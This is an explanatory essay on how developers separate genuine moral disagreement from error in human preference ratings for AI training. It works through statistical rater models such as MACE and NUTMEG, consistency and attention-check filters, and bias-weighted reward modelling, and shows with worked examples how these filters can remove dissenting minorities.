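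Chew and colleagues distinguish a rater's general tendency from their own interpretation by asking raters to review their answers. A rater who keeps missing sarcasm, for example, would reject their old labels. This method is sensible, but it gives priority to the judgments raters endorse on reflection, and that moral premise comes from outside the statistics.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses an older distinction from the social sciences: a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it is correct. Hana and Diego are both fairly reliable, but even if they agreed, their ratings might not be valid. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by an ambiguous task from errors caused by the AI model doing the labelling. But it counts errors by comparing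 labels with a ground truth, which nobody has for the kidney case.

### Testing for one truth or several

Chew and colleagues also offer a test of whether a task has one shared truth or several personal ones. They apply it to VariErr, the textual inference data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, in which annotators judged one another's explanations as well as their own. The test predicts whether annotator k will accept annotator i's label for item j:

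log-odds of acceptance = α + item_j + labeller_i + judge_k + pairing_ik

The constant α sets the average rate of acceptance. The item term is high for items whose labels nearly everyone accepts. The labeller term is high for annotators whose labels are generally convincing, and the judge term is high for annotators who accept almost anything. The pairing term measures whether one annotator is especially likely to accept another's labels. Most of the variation should come from the items if there is one truth and some items are hard, and from labellers and pairings if annotators have different truths.

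| Source | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1.16 | 49% |
| Items | 0.94 | 40% |
| Pairings | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labellers | 0.02 | 1% |

A typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but the table supports this only modestly. They say that if people have different truths, labellers and pairings should vary much more than items, whereas here they vary much less. Judges are the largest source of variation, which may only mean that some annotators were more lenient than others. There were only four annotators, and in four of the 16 pairings an annotator judged their own work, so the pairing term may partly reflect people's tendency to approve of their own reasons.

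Chew and colleagues themselves warn that finding stable groups of annotators who agree with each other doesn't prove there are several valid views. Two people may agree because they use the same bad shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences. Or one group may be experts and the other novices.

In their other analysis, the researchers first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. By that definition, ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error, though this is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. They then counted a label as an error if the annotator later rejected it. By this definition, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of error, and most of the variation came from differences between annotators rather than between items. The researchers had to define error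 before they could measure it, and changing the definition reversed the relationship between ambiguity and error.

### Giving suspect answers less influence

If a developer does have a view about which answers are biased, there is a neat way to build it into RLHF. Reward models usually assume that a rater picks response 1 over response 2 with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the values of the responses to the rater and b is a rationality parameter. If response 1 is better by 2 points and b is 1, the rater picks it 88% of the time. If b is 0, the rater is tossing a coin, and their choice tells us nothing about which response they value more.

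Developers normally use the same b for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask an AI model to estimate the probability D that bias influenced each choice, and then set

b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the chance of bias at which b falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets b = 0.98 and has nearly its full influence. A choice with a 90% chance gets b = 0.02, so the reward model treats it as almost random and learns very little from it.

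Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke common errors of reasoning. In one experiment, the biased answer beat the correct one in three out of four training comparisons. The model they started from gave the correct answer 42% of the time. Training with a fixed b reduced this to 2%, while training with the adjustable b raised it to 68%. The improvement depended on how well the AI judge identified each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the model trained with the adjustable b was over 80 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with a fixed b. For the four kinds on which the judge did little better than chance, it was at most 1 point more accurate.

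The researchers also used correct answers to choose θ and k, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's verdicts needed reversing. They could do this because the questions had correct answers. One question was about Linda, a former activist. People tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

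No such proof exists in the kidney case. The formula works equally well whether the developer tells the AI judge that sympathy for long waits is a bias, which removes the influence of ratings for B, or that favouring younger people is a bias, which removes the influence of ratings for A.

Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting an AI model overrule what people explicitly say, and ask what it means to recover a "true" preference that someone didn't express. They respond that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the question about Linda but a poor one for waiting time, because no experiment has shown that valuing waiting time is irrational. They also assume that a true preference lies beneath the biased answer, but Infante and colleagues deny that this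 is always so.

A developer doesn't need a perfect account of people's biases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, small errors in the assumed model of how people act on their values cause only small errors in the inferred values, and that improving the model improves the inference. This is reassuring if the developer's model is already roughly right, but mistaking someone's values for a bias is more than a small error.

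### How little a developer needs to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree with each other. Since behaviour alone can't support these judgments, people must share some normative assumptions. If a developer could build on the assumptions that nearly everybody shares, it would hardly matter that they don't come from data.

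Anchoring is a good example. People who have just heard a high but irrelevant number will offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one. In another post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong says he has never heard anyone argue that people value paying prices close to random numbers. He imagines that the seller compliments or insults the buyer instead, and the buyer's offer rises or falls as before, which seems less like a bias. If the exchange is also broadcast to the world, he thinks the change in price is perfectly rational. The behaviour is the same each time, but our opinion of what should matter to the buyer changes. He calls rationality mainly "a theory about what doesn't matter, or about what shouldn't matter".

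Ratings can reveal much about raters' values if we add one weak assumption about bias. Suppose 50% of raters choose B when it appears on the left of the screen, and 30% do when it appears on the right. Assume that position is morally irrelevant and that no rater is biased toward the option on the right. Then 30% choose B wherever it appears, 50% always choose A, and 20% choose whichever option is on the left. Among the 80% who are consistent, 37.5% favour B. *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* develops methods of this kind, and cautions that the preferences of inconsistent raters are harder to recover. In this example, if every rater has a preference, support for B among all raters could be between 30% and 50%, depending on what the other 20% prefer.

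But we can't use the assumption about position to decide whether the 30% are right to care about waiting time. People widely agree that trivial features are irrelevant, but they agree much less about whether the feature in dispute is. Weak assumptions can therefore remove some rating errors from a dataset without resolving its main disagreements.

Developers also make assumptions before they collect any ratings. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, and that choosing a few requires a theory of what people's values are like. If a survey about allocating kidneys never mentions the patients' ages, respondents can't use it to show that they care about age.

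Each of the five main views of moral error supplies a different assumption:

| View | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | People should judge relevantly similar cases alike, and certain differences, such as position on the screen, are irrelevant |
| False belief | A rater's values lie in the rule they apply, so a rating that depends on a false belief misrepresents them |
| Reflection | What a rater would accept after thinking under good conditions has more authority than their first answer |
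| Unreliable process | Certain influences, or certain ways of thinking, make moral judgments less trustworthy |
| No correction | Apart from slips, the ratings people give should stand as their values |

Leaving ratings alone, as in the last row, also requires an assumption. A developer who trains a system on uncorrected ratings treats raters as if they had almost no biases, which is a strong claim about the planner. The developer could instead argue that developers have no right to overrule people, but that is a moral premise too.

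In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong argues that a statement about what someone prefers is an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. This goes further than the theorem, because two explanations can fit all of a person's behaviour while only one is true, just as two suspects can fit all the evidence when only one committed the crime. A moral realist could also say that an assumption about what ought to matter is correct or incorrect, even though no set of ratings can show which. Either way, the developer needs such an assumption, and raters can challenge it only if the developer states it.

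## Whose ratings statistical filters remove

A developer with tens of thousands of raters can't ask each of them what they meant, so developers commonly use software to score the raters and drop those with the lowest scores. The main views of moral error differ on whether this also removes minority views, meaning moral positions that a smaller group of raters consistently holds. People who want to correct ratings hope that error and dissent look different in the data, while those who would leave ratings alone suspect that a filter mostly removes raters who disagree. Much of this dispute is about what filters do, which researchers can test.

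### Estimating competence from agreement

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, describe models of this type as treating each rater as a "noisy channel" between the true answer and the recorded one. For yes-or-no questions, the method works roughly like this:

1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a first guess at the true answer.
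2. Work out how often each rater says "yes" when the guessed answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
3. Guess the true answers again, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a rater who is right with probability q gets a weight of log(q ÷ (1 − q)). That is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. But an "error" here only means disagreeing with answers that the raters themselves produced, so raters who side with the majority gain weight, which strengthens the majority in the next round.

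MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes raters more simply. As Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues explain in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), it gives each rater a competence, θ, between 0 and 1. On each item, the rater gives the true answer with probability θ and otherwise "spams", which means answering from a personal habit, such as usually clicking "no", regardless of the item. MACE then estimates the true answers, competences and habits that best explain the ratings. A rater with competence 0.4 who otherwise tosses a coin will be right 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5).

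If a rater reads an item carefully and reaches a different conclusion from the supposed truth, both models can only count that rating as error or spam.

### A dissenter and a guesser with the same score

Suppose raters judge whether 100 chatbot responses are acceptable, yes or no. A majority and a minority of raters agree about 70 of the responses and hold opposite views on the other 30. Vera belongs to the minority and makes no mistakes, so she matches the majority on 70 responses. Leo belongs to the majority but gets bored, so he gives his real view on 40 responses and guesses on 60. About half of his guesses match the majority's view, so on average he also matches the majority on 70.

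The estimated true answers will normally be the majority's. Leo's competence is then 0.4, and so is Vera's if she departs from the majority's yeses as often as from its noes. A developer who dropped everyone below 0.5 would lose both of them. Yet their ratings differ in other ways:

| | Vera | Leo, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the majority | 70 | 70 |
| Departures on the 30 disputed items | 30 | 9 |
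| Departures on the other 70 items | 0 | 21 |
| Matches with a second rater of the same kind | 100 | 58 |

Leo's 60 guesses fall on about 18 disputed items and 42 others, and half of each are wrong. His departures from the majority are therefore scattered, while Vera's all fall on the same 30 items. Another careful rater who shares the minority view would agree with Vera on every item. Leo and a second guesser would agree on only 58% of items, because they agree only when both match the majority (0.7 × 0.7) or both depart from it (0.3 × 0.3).

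To see whether minority raters depart from the majority in the same way, the developer has to compare their ratings item by item, and there may not be enough ratings. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation, so two minority raters may seldom rate the same item. A shared departure also doesn't prove that their view is sound, because people can share a misreading, like the American raters who didn't know a British slur.

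A rater lazier than Leo could match the majority more often than Vera does. If the majority finds 75 of the 100 responses acceptable, someone who clicks "acceptable" every time without reading will match it 75 times.

### Filters tried on known spammers

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether filters make this mistake with real people. They used two datasets that still included raters identified as spammers. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people in the United States each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Aroyo and colleagues had flagged 19 of these raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers about their working lives, 40 of whom had been flagged.

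Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE, by average agreement with each of the other raters, and by CrowdTruth, which scores agreement but makes some allowance for ambiguous items. They then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked raters. Removing nobody is correct for 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey workers, because that many were genuine. On the survey, no method beat this. On DICES, MACE and average agreement did slightly better, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2 to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

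The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of the spammers. Fleisig and colleagues say this happened because most spammers gave answers that were statistically much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer. All three methods were fairly good at catching simulated spammers who answered at random. They mostly failed to catch those who always gave the most common answer, although MACE caught all of these on DICES.

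This is good evidence against heavy filtering by agreement, though it comes from only two datasets, and some of the flagged people may have been genuine. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of raters this way, but some developers may remove many more. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) uses a rule of thumb that marks workers as spammers when their agreement with others falls outside the standard deviation for the task. If agreement follows a bell curve, about 16% of workers fall more than one standard deviation below the average on any one measure, even when all are honest.

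### Testing for a second answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask villagers which illnesses are contagious without already knowing what the villagers believe. In 1986, A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory, which estimates a culture's answers and each person's knowledge of them at the same time. An answer counts as correct if it matches the culture's shared belief, so a villager can score highly even if that belief is false.

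The theory assumes that everyone draws on one answer key, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally competent on all the items. Suppose two people know the answer to a yes-or-no question with probabilities D₁ and D₂, and toss a coin when they don't. They always agree when both know the answer and agree half the time otherwise, so the probability that they agree is

M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) ÷ 2

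which rearranges to 2M − 1 = D₁D₂. The left side is their agreement, corrected for chance. With three people there are three pairs, which is enough to work out all three competences without an answer key.

The same formula can reveal a second answer key. Vera agrees with a perfect majority rater on 70 of the 100 items, so her competence on the majority's key is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. If there were only one key, her corrected agreement with another rater of competence 0.4 would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the two would agree on 58 items. Leo and his fellow guesser do agree on 58, but Vera and her fellow dissenter agree on all 100, which a single key can't explain.

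Researchers check all pairs of raters at once with factor analysis, which breaks the table of agreements into separate patterns and measures the size of each. If the raters share one answer key, one pattern should dominate. By a common rule of thumb, it should be at least three times the size of the next largest.

This rule can miss a minority. If 80 majority raters and 20 minority raters answer the 100 items without errors, the two patterns have sizes 84 and 16. The ratio is above 5, so the data pass as having one key, and all 20 dissenters look like poor informants. If the groups are equal in size, the pattern sizes are 70 and 30, and the data fail the test. A developer should therefore also check which raters stand out in the second pattern. In the unequal case, they are mainly the 20 dissenters. Later versions of the theory fit several keys and match each person to one.

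### A separate answer for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, build several answer keys into a model much like MACE. The developer first assigns every rater to a group. The model then describes how the ratings came about:

1. Each group has its own true answer to each item, and every answer is equally likely beforehand.
2. For each rater and item, chance decides whether the rater makes an effort. The probability of effort is the rater's competence, θ.
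3. A rater who makes an effort gives their group's true answer.
4. A rater who doesn't answers from personal habit, and may match the group's answer by luck.

The software infers the most probable answers and competences from the ratings. Vera's 30 departures fit the minority's key, so with enough data her estimated competence is near 1, while Leo's stays near 0.4.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew everyone's true views. They created 150 raters, with 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and 500 items, each with two possible labels and five ratings. Across many runs, they varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters spammed. NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more, MACE and the other older methods got the minority's answers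 wrong more often, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them.

NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had fewer minority ratings to work with. With five ratings drawn at random from these 150 people, about a third of items get no minority rater. For those items, NUTMEG has to estimate the minority's answer from how the minority rated other items on which the majority gave the same answer. Minority accuracy also fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from zero to 25% of ratings. In a further simulation, five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of raters. When it made up 10%, accuracy was still below 92% with 15 ratings per item.

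The simulation's assumptions also favored NUTMEG. The simulated raters came in two known groups, each with one true answer per item, and careless raters answered at random, which real spammers often don't do. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups agreed about nearly everything, so a developer could mistake noise for a difference in values.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings by training AI models to predict how different demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of text. Cleaning the ratings with NUTMEG improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

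### Who chooses the groups

NUTMEG protects a minority only if the developer has defined a group that matches it. In the kidney example, suppose 12 of 100 raters think a long wait should outweigh extra years of life, and 10 of these have been on dialysis. If the developer groups raters by gender and the 12 are six women and six men, the majority in each group outvotes them, and NUTMEG treats all 12 as careless. If the developer instead groups raters by whether they have been on dialysis, and no one else has, the 10 get their own answer key, but the other two are still outvoted.

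*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that safety ratings did not clearly vary by gender alone, or by most racial categories alone. But women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, and more among White and South Asian raters. A developer who compared only women with men would average these opposite patterns together and could miss them.

Software could form the groups from raters' answers, so that the developer wouldn't have to guess which traits matter. Ivey and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. However, raters who click "acceptable" every time agree with each other perfectly, so software that groups people by their answers might put these raters in their own group and treat their answers as correct for that group.

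Neither approach protects a lone dissenter. NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group who makes an effort gives the same answer. If only one rater in the dataset believes that waiting creates a claim, that rater's answers look like spam in any group. The developer could treat every rater as a separate group, but then all of Leo's guesses would count as his sincere views. To tell a lone dissenter from a careless rater, the developer needs other evidence, such as the rater's reasons or answers to a repeated question.

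### Removing raters who seem inconsistent

A filter doesn't have to compare raters with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking whether each rater is consistent, and they sort responses into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes.** The rater has no view and answers only to complete the task. The political scientist Philip Converse described this in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their own answers months earlier.
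- **Constructed preferences.** The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form a different one next time.
- **Measurement artifacts.** The answer comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it.
- **Genuine preferences.** The rater has a real view, which usually survives repetition and rewording.

They would discard non-attitudes (answers with no real opinion behind them) or give them less weight, but keep disagreements between genuine preferences. This is a sensible aim, and a lone dissenter's ratings would be kept if their view was steady.

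Their clearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which a person scored identical responses at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, meaning answers given without a view. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. Their best examples of non-attitudes therefore come from exchanges that raise few moral questions.

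They studied how inconsistency affects harm labels using PluriHarms, in which 100 Americans had scored the harm in 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so they measured consistency indirectly. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied as much within a theme as in a random selection. They took a ratio well below 1 as a sign of a stable preference, since the rater had scored prompts on the same theme similarly.

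The weakness of this measure is that prompts on the same theme can deserve different scores. In this invented example, two raters each score five prompts about children and five about money, which run from innocent to dangerous:

| Rater | Prompts about children | Prompts about money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.03 |
| Ugo | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |

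Tess gives an innocent question about children 80 and a dangerous request about money 20. Ugo rates each prompt by what it asks for. By this measure, Tess is very consistent and Ugo is no better than random. This is a real problem for *PluriHarms*, because Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose its prompts to span 11 levels of harm, from benign to plainly harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent half makes the labels stricter. Race, gender, age, education, income and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency. A developer could apply this filter, find the sample as diverse as before, and still have lost much of the lenient side of a moral disagreement.

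The paper's summary says that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The details suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, and dropping either half moves the overall average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points. To compare labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and draws from the inconsistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two, although a developer would use only one of these filters.

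However large the shift in the average, it shows only that the raters who were removed scored differently from those who stayed. They may have had no real views, or they may have been sincerely more lenient. The size of the shift doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, because dropping the consistent half instead would move the average by the same 6.6 points in the other direction. Removing errors that were as often too high as too low would hardly move the average, so a large shift is a reason to look more closely at whose ratings were removed.

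Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models. A direct check would be to show the removed raters the same prompts again. If Ugo gives nearly the same scores next month, his scores reflect a view. A developer may want stricter labels because missing a dangerous prompt is worse than blocking a harmless one. That developer can lower the average score at which a prompt counts as harmful from 50 to 40, which makes the moral choice openly and doesn't treat lenient raters as unreliable.

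### How much groups differ

A filter based on agreement will tend to give lower scores to members of a group that sees harm differently from most raters. Ivey and colleagues cite evidence of such a difference from a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In PluriHarms, more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones.

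In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when they included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained about 27%. Knowing that a rater is a liberal man is therefore little help in predicting how he will score a particular prompt. Developers can't assume that a demographically balanced sample includes every moral view, or that someone who departs from the average for their group has made a mistake.

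The group whose ratings a filter is most likely to remove may also change with the material. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) compared each group's majority vote with everyone else's on two collections of online comments, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On comments from YouTube news channels, Democratic women scored 0.085, the lowest of any group, although all Democrats together scored 0.32 and all women together 0.41. On comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, Democratic women scored 0.33, one of the highest scores.

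In DICES-350, the expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. A developer who used the expert labels to test raters would tend to mark down the more lenient raters, much as Ghafouri and colleagues' filter does.

### Whom quality checks exclude

Many quality checks don't depend on agreement. Developers can look for impossibly fast answers, or include questions that anyone who is reading will get right. Such checks are much fairer to Vera, but some groups may still fail them more often. DICES-350 offers a rare chance to look, because Aroyo and colleagues published the make-up of the sample both before and after they removed 19 people:

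| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The checks removed men almost three times as often as women. The numbers for Black and White raters are almost the same. A gap as large as the one between men and women would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, but when 123 people are divided in several ways, one of the divisions could easily look uneven by chance. A higher removal rate also doesn't show that a check is unfair, since more of the men may have rushed.

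Attention checks may remove different groups. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) omitted them, partly because earlier research had found that they leave young and less educated people underrepresented. In DICES-350, however, the youngest raters did not fail unusually often. If less educated people fail more often in general, and also tend to see more harm, as they did in PluriHarms, then attention checks would make harm labels more lenient, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues' filter makes them stricter.

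Checks that remove many people can substantially change the makeup of a sample. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), about 25% of recruits failed attention checks, minimum time requirements or later quality criteria. At that rate, a hypothetical group of 100 recruits would lose 25. If 30 of the 100 belonged to a minority, and 12 of those 30 failed along with 13 of the other 70, the minority's share would fall from 30% to 24%.

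Asking raters for reasons may be a better way to keep dissenters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a project that collected preferences in several countries, required raters to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The project removed more than 350 people who had repeatedly failed quality or performance checks, including some who had pasted in text or seemed to have used AI to write their answers. Vera could easily explain her 30 unusual ratings, but Leo would struggle to justify his guesses. Reviewers would have to judge whether an explanation fits the item, not whether they agree with it or like how it is written.

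Outsiders can seldom check whom a filter removed, because developers tend to discard the ratings along with the raters. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that had several people's answers to each question and still included known spammers. Developers could keep the removed ratings in a separate file, with the reason for each removal, and ask a random sample of the removed raters some of the same questions again. If many of them repeat their answers and can explain them, the filter has been removing people like Vera.
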